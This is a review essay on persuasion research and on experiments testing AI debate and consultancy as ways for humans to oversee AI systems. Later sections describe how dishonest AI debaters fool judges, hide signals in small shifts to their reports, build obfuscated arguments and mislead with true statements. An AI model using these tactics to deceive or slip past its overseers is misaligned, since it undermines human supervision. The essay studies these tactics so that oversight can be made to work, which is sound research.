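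O'Keefe's results fit this explanation only in part. Advertisements were more credible when they admitted drawbacks, perhaps because buyers expect advertisers to hide every fault. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were no more credible than one-sided ones. Messages that answered the opposing arguments were more credible, but a speaker who raises an objection to defeat it isn't admitting much. People may instead take a good answer as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

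### Arguments still to come

The psychologist William McGuire proposed that refutation works like a vaccine. People who see a weak attack on their beliefs, along with a reply, should resist a stronger attack later. In McGuire (1961), participants read messages of about 600 words that either supported a belief or refuted arguments against it, and marked their agreement on a 15-point scale. In McGuire's experiments from this period, refutations generally protected beliefs better than supporting arguments did. The experiments mostly concerned beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, so people had little practice in defending them.

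Inoculation should help an advocate most when an opponent speaks afterwards. An experiment that measures opinions right after a single message can't detect this benefit, so it may underestimate how much refutation helps in a dispute.

### Stealing thunder

Trial lawyers often disclose a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it in two mock trials. In the first, 257 students read or heard an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in a third the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second, 148 students heard a negligence case in which the damaging fact concerned the plaintiff's main witness, who disclosed it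 in one version. In both experiments, the fact did significantly less harm if the side it hurt disclosed it first.

Disclosure does not usually beat a secret that stays secret. In most of the studies that Kotowski reviews, people were most persuasive if nobody mentioned the bad news, less so if they revealed it themselves, and least if somebody else did. Suppose a lawyer has a 60% chance of winning if a fact never comes out, 50% after disclosing it and 40% if the opponent reveals it. The lawyer should then disclose only if the opponent is more likely than not to reveal it. (One study produced a different order. When the bad news was that a person asking for a date had recently had a curable sexually transmitted disease, 70% accepted if the person admitted it, 60% if nobody mentioned it and 50% if someone else revealed it.)

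Researchers disagree about why disclosing a damaging fact about one's own case helps. Williams and colleagues found evidence that disclosure makes the discloser more credible, which then affects the verdict. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that jurors reinterpreted the fact as less damaging. According to Kotowski, Dolnik and colleagues could not confirm that credibility was responsible. Kotowski objects that neither team measured trustworthiness and expertise separately, and that disclosure could both increase credibility and change how jurors interpret the fact. But Kotowski's own experiment, which compared legal and other settings, didn't support its hypotheses.

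Dolnik and colleagues also found that the tactic worked even when the lawyer did not try to play down the fact, and whether or not opposing counsel also mentioned it. The tactic stopped working when opposing counsel told jurors that the lawyer had used it on them. A reminder from the other side had a similar effect in the experiment with the promised alibi witness.

Studies of companies also suggest that the tactic depends on what the audience thinks of the speaker. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), disclosing a crisis early worked for an organization when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that self-disclosure helped only companies with a poor reputation, by making them seem more trustworthy. Companies that people already trusted may have had little trust left to gain.

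If the prosecutor is certain to reveal a defendant's previous conviction, the defense lawyer may disclose it first. Jurors learn the same fact either way, so the order shouldn't change what the conviction implies about guilt. The disclosure is also weak evidence of the lawyer's honesty, since a dishonest lawyer in that position would disclose it too. Jurors are therefore probably right to ignore the disclosure once the prosecutor explains that it was tactical. But opposing counsel can make the same accusation against a lawyer who volunteers a fact that nobody else would have found, and that disclosure deserves some credit.

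### Hearing only one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, studied how well people allow for the other side's arguments when they know that side exists but haven't heard from it. In one case, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Everyone read the same background facts. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. The arguments contained no new facts and were easy to predict from the background.

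In the first experiment, 137 students read six cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. They also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. In the third experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers.

| | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
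| Predicted votes for the plaintiff, videos | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The predictions of students who read only one side still leaned towards that side, even though the researchers repeatedly told them that the jurors had heard both. These students were also more confident. Their ranges averaged 10.4 votes in the first experiment, compared with 11.1 for students who read both sides, although their predictions were no more accurate and often less so. The difference is less than one vote, but people who know less should give wider ranges. One side's arguments form a consistent story, and Brenner and colleagues suggest that people take consistency as a reason for confidence.

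The bias was greatest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments. In a fourth experiment, with 149 students, the gap between those who saw only the plaintiff's side and those who saw only the defendant's averaged 7.1 votes. It fell to 2.7 when students first rated how strong they expected the missing arguments to be. On average, these students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. The other students' bias therefore probably came more from forgetting to think about the missing side than from underestimating it.

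These students predicted other people's votes, which isn't quite the same as reaching a verdict. Still, the results suggest that someone who hears only one adviser, as in AI consultancy, needs more than a reminder that another side exists.

### When the opponent can reply

In most experiments on sidedness, a single speaker chooses which opposing arguments to mention and how to word them. The speaker can pick a weak objection, or state a strong one badly, and then defeat it. In a dispute with the landlord, however, the tenant would present the inventory as forcefully as possible. If the landlord said that the earlier photograph showed no burn, the tenant could answer that somebody might have burnt the worktop in the ten days before the tenancy began. The average advantage of refutational messages does not show how much would remain after such a reply.

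Mentioning an argument without answering it may do less harm when there is an opponent. A lone speaker who does this may give the audience an objection they hadn't thought of, but the adjudicator will read the inventory whether or not the landlord mentions it. The experiments on stealing thunder are closer to this situation, because in some versions the other side repeats the damaging fact. But they still involve one fact that one side would rather hide, while in the deposit dispute each side has several claims to make and several to answer.

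Few of these studies vary whether the audience can check the refutation. The landlord could answer the inventory by showing the photograph, which the adjudicator can examine, or by saying, "We agreed when we signed that it meant knife scratches", which the adjudicator can't confirm. Both replies are refutational, so an average for refutational messages doesn't show whether the photograph would persuade more. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many experiments in which strong arguments gained a larger advantage over weak ones when people examined the message more closely. Close attention might therefore favour the photograph. But the strong arguments in those experiments had good evidence and sound reasoning, and an invented conversation can sound like good evidence to someone who can't check it.

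## How well do people judge debates between AI systems?

In an AI debate, unlike in most experiments on two-sided messages, each side can answer the other. Since 2022, several teams have measured how often human judges of these debates choose the right answer. Some judges could read the document in dispute, others saw only selected quotations from it, and others saw only the arguments. Judges have been most accurate when they could not read the source but could rely on the quotations they were shown.

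### Stories the judge could skim

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used human writers in place of AI systems. Fourteen freelancers argued for answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. The writers backed each argument with one to three excerpts from the text and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

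The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could open the whole story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the excerpts, and in a third they had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story.

The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. On the half of the questions whose wrong answers had passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

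The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a reply to each argument. It also kept only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and replies, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

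One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer named bounty hunters instead. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation was genuine, so confirming it could not settle the question. The writer with the right answer also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No excerpt can prove that, but a judge with the whole story could check.

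### Quotations from a hidden text

In later experiments, judges could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only what they wrote, with software highlighting exact quotes from the story. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. In nine out of ten debates, judges' initial probabilities were within five percentage points of 50–50.

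With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 took over both roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference between them. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, humans fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

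Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they assigned to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. On this measure, the average judge in a human debate did better than someone who answered 50–50 at the start and stopped, but the average judge in each of the other three conditions did worse.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. Software again marked which quotations matched the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. People who could read the stories without a time limit had scored 89% on a wider set of these questions.

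Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Questioning two rival senders helped in the experiment by Anbarci and colleagues, but those receivers had no quotations to rely on.

### What the quotations did

A confirmed quotation shows only that the words appear in the story, not what they mean or what the debater left out. The debater chooses which lines to quote for the judge to check, though an opponent can quote the lines the debater would rather hide.

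Having an opponent may also make a debater's unquoted claims more believable. Human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story per session and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a lone consultant's word, so the consultant has to keep quoting. In a debate, a claim gains credibility if the opponent can't refute it. In the alien ship case, a judge who couldn't see the full story could reason that the other debater would have quoted any mention of bounty hunters.

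The figures only weakly support this idea. Most of the extra quotation came from longer sessions, since consultancies averaged 4 rounds and debates 2.7. Consultants quoted only about 11% more per round. The inference from an opponent's silence also fails if the opponent overlooked the line, which happens often enough to matter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of a wrong verdict in their debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

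Judges also made mistakes. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A wrong verdict could have more than one cause. In consultancies, by contrast, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

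Judges also tended to turn firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Tenney and colleagues found the same spillover with confident witnesses. It usually helped the judges, since one debater in each pair was defending a wrong answer. But honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In about one in twelve wrong verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

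Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show confirmed evidence to the judge. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and a judge who hasn't read the story could not tell. They tested this only with an AI judge, which did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable results for debate come from experiments that create an artificial barrier by keeping the reference material from the judge. A person who wanted to know about the alien ship would just read the story. The hidden text stands in for knowledge that an AI system has and its supervisor can't get. This works reasonably well if the knowledge is in a huge archive, but poorly if the AI system reasons better than its supervisor, who could then read everything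 and still not follow it.

### Code the judges couldn't follow

Researchers at New York University tried to study that second kind of gap. They hired five people who could not program, all of whom had judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the code would produce. They had all the information but lacked the skill to check most of what the AI systems said about the code.

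The judges also had a search engine, but they visited fewer than one website on average in each of two pilots, which had ten debates and ten consultancies apiece. An obvious tactic would have been to ask both systems what to search for.

The researchers then abandoned the project in that form, because the models were not good enough at defending wrong answers. On easy questions the models argued badly for the wrong answer, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. Judges did well even with a single consultant, so there was little deception for a debate to expose. The researchers did not treat this as evidence against debate, and the pilots are not evidence for it. They don't show whether a person could judge between two skilled debaters on a subject that the person doesn't understand.

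### Judges with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had views on the topic, unlike people judging questions about a fictional story. From 650 people, the researchers selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges decided whether claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles.

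The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which received relevant sources and cited them. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. (Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those.)

| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
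| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but a consultant made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges slightly better. Sceptical judges finished 4.7 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for mainstream judges was 15.2 points.

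When a single adviser, called a consultant, changed a judge's mind, that was poor evidence that the consultant was right. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, but judges who began with the right answer still switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

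Judges also became overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is much worse.

These judges had lived through the pandemic, so they could compare an argument with what they remembered, which judges of an invented story can't do. But memory is an unreliable check and may favour what a person already believes.

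### Nothing to look up

The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), took even more evidence away from the judge. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments. They told participants not to consult the internet, books or chatbots, and the debaters had no hidden document to quote. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion.

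Before the debate, participants said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed it. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. The debates were about more specific statements. In one, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then gave up. The debater with the true statement pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who remembered Concorde could check this, but other judges had to trust the debater.

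Of the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 who heard a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 after, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose more with a consultant, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with a debate, from 58 to 68.

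The 19 switches against four are good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth. But with 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also began ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate on supersonic flights, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who answered about the debated statement itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the participants' accuracy was not significantly above chance.

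Judges who can't check an argument may go by how well a debater presents it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also took 216 people who had judged debates and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate without seeing each other's votes. The accuracy of the groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study. After the debate, the weighted verdict was right for two more of the 72 groups than the simple majority was.

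Simple probability explains most of the benefit of voting. About 59% of the judges in the experiments that supplied these groups were right after the debate. If three such people vote independently, all three are right 20% of the time and exactly two are right 43% of the time, so the majority is right 63% of the time. Carro and colleagues found almost exactly this rate. Voting lowers a group's accuracy when its members are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore made the groups look less accurate than individual judges before the debate and more accurate after it, which enlarged the improvement.

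Judges did not become more accurate by discussing a debate with each other. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

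Discussion can also lead a panel member to give up a right answer. Carro and colleagues saw signs of this in panels of AI judges, though they report no such test for people. When three copies of one model disagreed, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. With panels of three, these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

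### Comparing the studies

The table gives judges' accuracy with no arguments, after a consultancy and after a debate. For the last two studies, the no-argument figures show how accurate the same judges were before the consultancy or debate, with the debate group's figure first.

| Study | What the judge had to go on | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | The story for five minutes, with excerpts | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
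| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Confirmed quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Confirmed quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Confirmed quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments that cited sources | 63%, 61% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments alone | 41%, 51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges with confirmed quotations were the most accurate, and hearing arguments improved their accuracy the most. Their confidence also better predicted whether they were right. Of the debate verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right in Khan and colleagues' study and 74% in Carro and colleagues' study.

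The studies differ in too many other ways to credit the quotations for the gap in accuracy. A judge who has never heard of a story starts with no opinion and learns something from every line, but Rahman and colleagues chose people because they had opinions, and Carro and colleagues made sure that about half began with a mistaken one. The questions about stories had answers that careful readers agreed on, and a few well-chosen lines could often point to them. The debaters ranged from students to a model released about two years after GPT-4-Turbo. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

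Debate's lead over consultancy hardly varied. It was ten points with Michael and colleagues' human debaters, ten in the studies by Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, and nine in Carro and colleagues' study, though that last lead could be due to chance. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which debated badly. If confirmed quotations were the main reason that debate beats consultancy, the lead should have shrunk when they were absent. It may have held because consultants could quote too, so quotations might raise accuracy under both methods, while having an opponent adds a separate benefit. The four studies can only suggest this, because their designs differ so much.

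None of these studies tested how human judges respond when one side's arguments become checkable and the other side's stay the same. Parrish and colleagues added or removed excerpts for both answers together. Their closest result is a correlation from the first study, where writers could attach up to three excerpts to an answer. They measured how much an answer's share of judges' choices changed when judges saw the arguments as well as the story. This change was 4.2 percentage points higher for each extra excerpt and 1.2 points higher for every ten extra words of argument. But the writers decided how many excerpts to use, and may have found more of them for answers that were easier to defend.

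No study has directly measured how people decide when one AI debater offers a confirmed quotation and the other a plausible explanation that nobody can confirm. Khan and colleagues' judges must often have faced that choice, since each debater mixed quotations with interpretation. But the researchers told them to trust only confirmed quotations, so their verdicts don't show how much weight they would have given each kind of claim without that instruction.

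## Can a few checks make a judge worse?

A judge who misreads the result of a check can do worse than one who checked nothing, as AI judges did in a 2026 experiment. In theory, extra checks can't hurt a judge who knows how far to trust them, because such a judge could always ignore the results. This assumes that the advocates don't change what they say in response to the checks. Some checks seem to help, since human judges of AI debates did best when software confirmed the debaters' quotations.

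### One question, two or twenty

The researcher had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The debaters could read the description of the world, but the judge saw only the debate.

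The judge could put a few questions to a fact-checker, another copy of the model that did have the description. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported a statement, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
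| Llama 3 8B (smaller) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

With two questions, the larger judge made 30 mistakes instead of six. The smaller judge's mistakes rose from 59 to 68 with one question, which could easily be chance, and to 83 with two. The figure for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge who was wrong 1.9% of the time would get all 39 right almost half the time, so the experiment can't show that 20 questions are better than none.

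The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without questions and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In the first, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked the fact-checker about a roughly true statement by the honest debater and got a misleading "no". The judge once asked, for example, whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the government had paid, but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but its "no" made a mostly accurate claim look false.

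In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the fact-checker had correctly confirmed something the dishonest debater said, but the fact was irrelevant. In the blockade debate, the dishonest debater stressed that the rival had kept control of the mountain passes. A judge could confirm that without learning anything about which economy fared better.

Neither result was a good reason to change a verdict. Without questions, the larger judge was right in 312 debates and wrong in six, odds of 52 to 1. On average, a fact-check should have overturned its verdict only if that result was more than 52 times as likely when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. Some debates were probably closer than others, and in those a weaker result could be enough. The checks could correct only six verdicts, but they could spoil 312. A less accurate judge has more to gain from checking, though the smaller judge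 didn't gain either.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with human judges, so it is still only a hypothesis that people would do the same. Both judges were weak models by the standards of 2026, and the larger one was less easily swayed by irrelevant confirmations, so a capable person might rarely make that mistake. A more careful fact-checker might prevent most of the misleading answers. Seeing one card helped human receivers a great deal in the two-card game, but they couldn't misread the card and it always counted towards the total, so they had no chance to make either mistake.

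### True statements that mislead

There is better evidence that people draw false conclusions from true statements. Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to mislead on purpose. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested it in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, always planned commercial development.

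The owners asked the buyer about this directly. Some buyers told the truth and some said they would build housing. Others gave a true but misleading answer, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial development | Lowest price they would accept | Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (out of 7) | Buyer's honesty, rated afterwards (out of 7) |
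|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The misleading answer worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The owners couldn't check anything. If they had looked up the buyer's past projects, they would have found that the answer was accurate, and might have become even surer of the wrong conclusion. The experiment didn't test this, but it shows that people can fail to notice when an answer doesn't address what they asked.

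One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors said she had not collected the data for the negotiation experiment, and the fourth didn't know.

People also seem more comfortable misleading with the truth than lying. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked about past problems, some participants could either admit them or say that the car had never had any. Others could either admit them or say, truthfully, that the car had recently started in freezing weather. The misleading truth gave participants a 60% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus, compared with 80% for the lie, yet 71% of those offered it chose it, compared with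 55% of those offered the lie.

Checks give advocates another reason to prefer misleading truths, and may also push their lies towards matters that nobody can check. *Promoting Less Complex and More Honest Price Negotiations* describes an experiment in which 50 people negotiated the price of a used car using authenticated data about it. About 10% of their statements about the data were false, significantly fewer than without authentication. But deception about the price rose by 185%, and seven of the 11 claims to have a better offer elsewhere were lies. The debaters in the experiment with invented worlds couldn't adapt like this, because the judge asked questions only after the debate.

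But a judge who notices a misleading truth shouldn't assume that the speaker is dishonest. *When intents to educate can misinform* points out that speakers can also mislead by accident, without realizing how listeners will take their words.

### Winning honestly and hinting at something else

A debater can also use truthful evidence to influence what a judge believes about something other than the question being debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe may be right, and may win with accurate evidence, while choosing evidence which hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict on the bridge but may also blame the maintenance crew.

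In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is off by more than a set tolerance. The debater can shift each report slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the verdict. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent almost never has grounds for a challenge, and the verdict stays nearly as reliable. But the small signals add up, so a long debate can reveal a lot. An opponent can catch a steady shift by averaging the errors over many steps, because random errors tend to cancel out, but the judge then has more to check.

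These theorems measure how much extra information a debate carries. They don't show that this information would mislead anyone, and the hint about maintenance might be true. Older research provides evidence that people are open to this kind of influence. According to *JANUS* (2026), which tests how AI models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret information.

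A speaker can mislead a judge just by leaving out a relevant fact. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who chooses which variables to disclose and offers a story about how they are connected. The sender can sometimes pass off a correlation as a cause without contradicting the facts. For example, a vitamin company could show that its customers live longer and not mention that they are also richer, and a judge who checked its figures would find them correct.

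### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent could point out that the vitamin company's customers are richer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem, in which an opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims, the debate moved to one of them, and the process repeated until the judge could decide.

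This format worked poorly for arguments in which every claim was true but the overall implication was misleading, because the opponent had to pick a single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano fixed that by letting the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. They found no fix for "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments built so that neither debater knows which few steps are flawed.

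Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller factors, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none, and support this by claiming that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. The debater can keep splitting the range in half in the same way. After about 2,000 splits, the debater is claiming only that a single number is not a factor. The judge can check this with one division, and will almost certainly find that it is true.

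Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. But they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The general method is to find a statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, and defend a false answer with two claims, "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, my answer is right". Exactly one of them is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false because the answer is wrong, and if *A* is false, the first claim is false. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, until any given step is very unlikely to be the false one.

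A judge learns almost nothing about whether a long argument is sound by checking a few of its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to have one flawed step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If all 20 are correct, the probability that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. A judge who treats those 20 correct steps as strong evidence that the argument is sound will be far too confident.

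The judge can't reject every long argument, because the true answer may need one too. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it isn't clear how often those flaws would go undetected.

### Betting on where the flaw is

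*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, and a human judges the last claim. The prover scores points for identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities and loses points for naming the wrong direction.

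Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, disputes the 90% as too low and sends the claim to the human, the prover gains 0.1 points (1 − 0.9) when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because it would have to be able to locate the flaw to gain from it.

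However, a dishonest estimator could use small doubts to defeat a correct argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, the estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and claim that exactly one of them is. By these estimates, the conclusion has no chance of being true. But each probability is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains little by correcting any of them.

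Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims can have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If 40 of 60 studies do, at least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority can't exceed 4%, however the errors are related. In the chain of 100 steps, the same 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to fail.

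The format will reject a true answer that has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because a judge can't tell a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable. The prover also has to know whether each of its claims is true, and the estimator may need much more computing power as the number of claims at each step grows.

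The guarantee is a mathematical proof, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The proof assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where the human misreads that claim.

### A claim to check or a witness to believe

A simpler way to help a judge is to have a critic point out what to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one copy of a strong AI model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the first copy also defended its answer to the judge without a critic.

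The researchers scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
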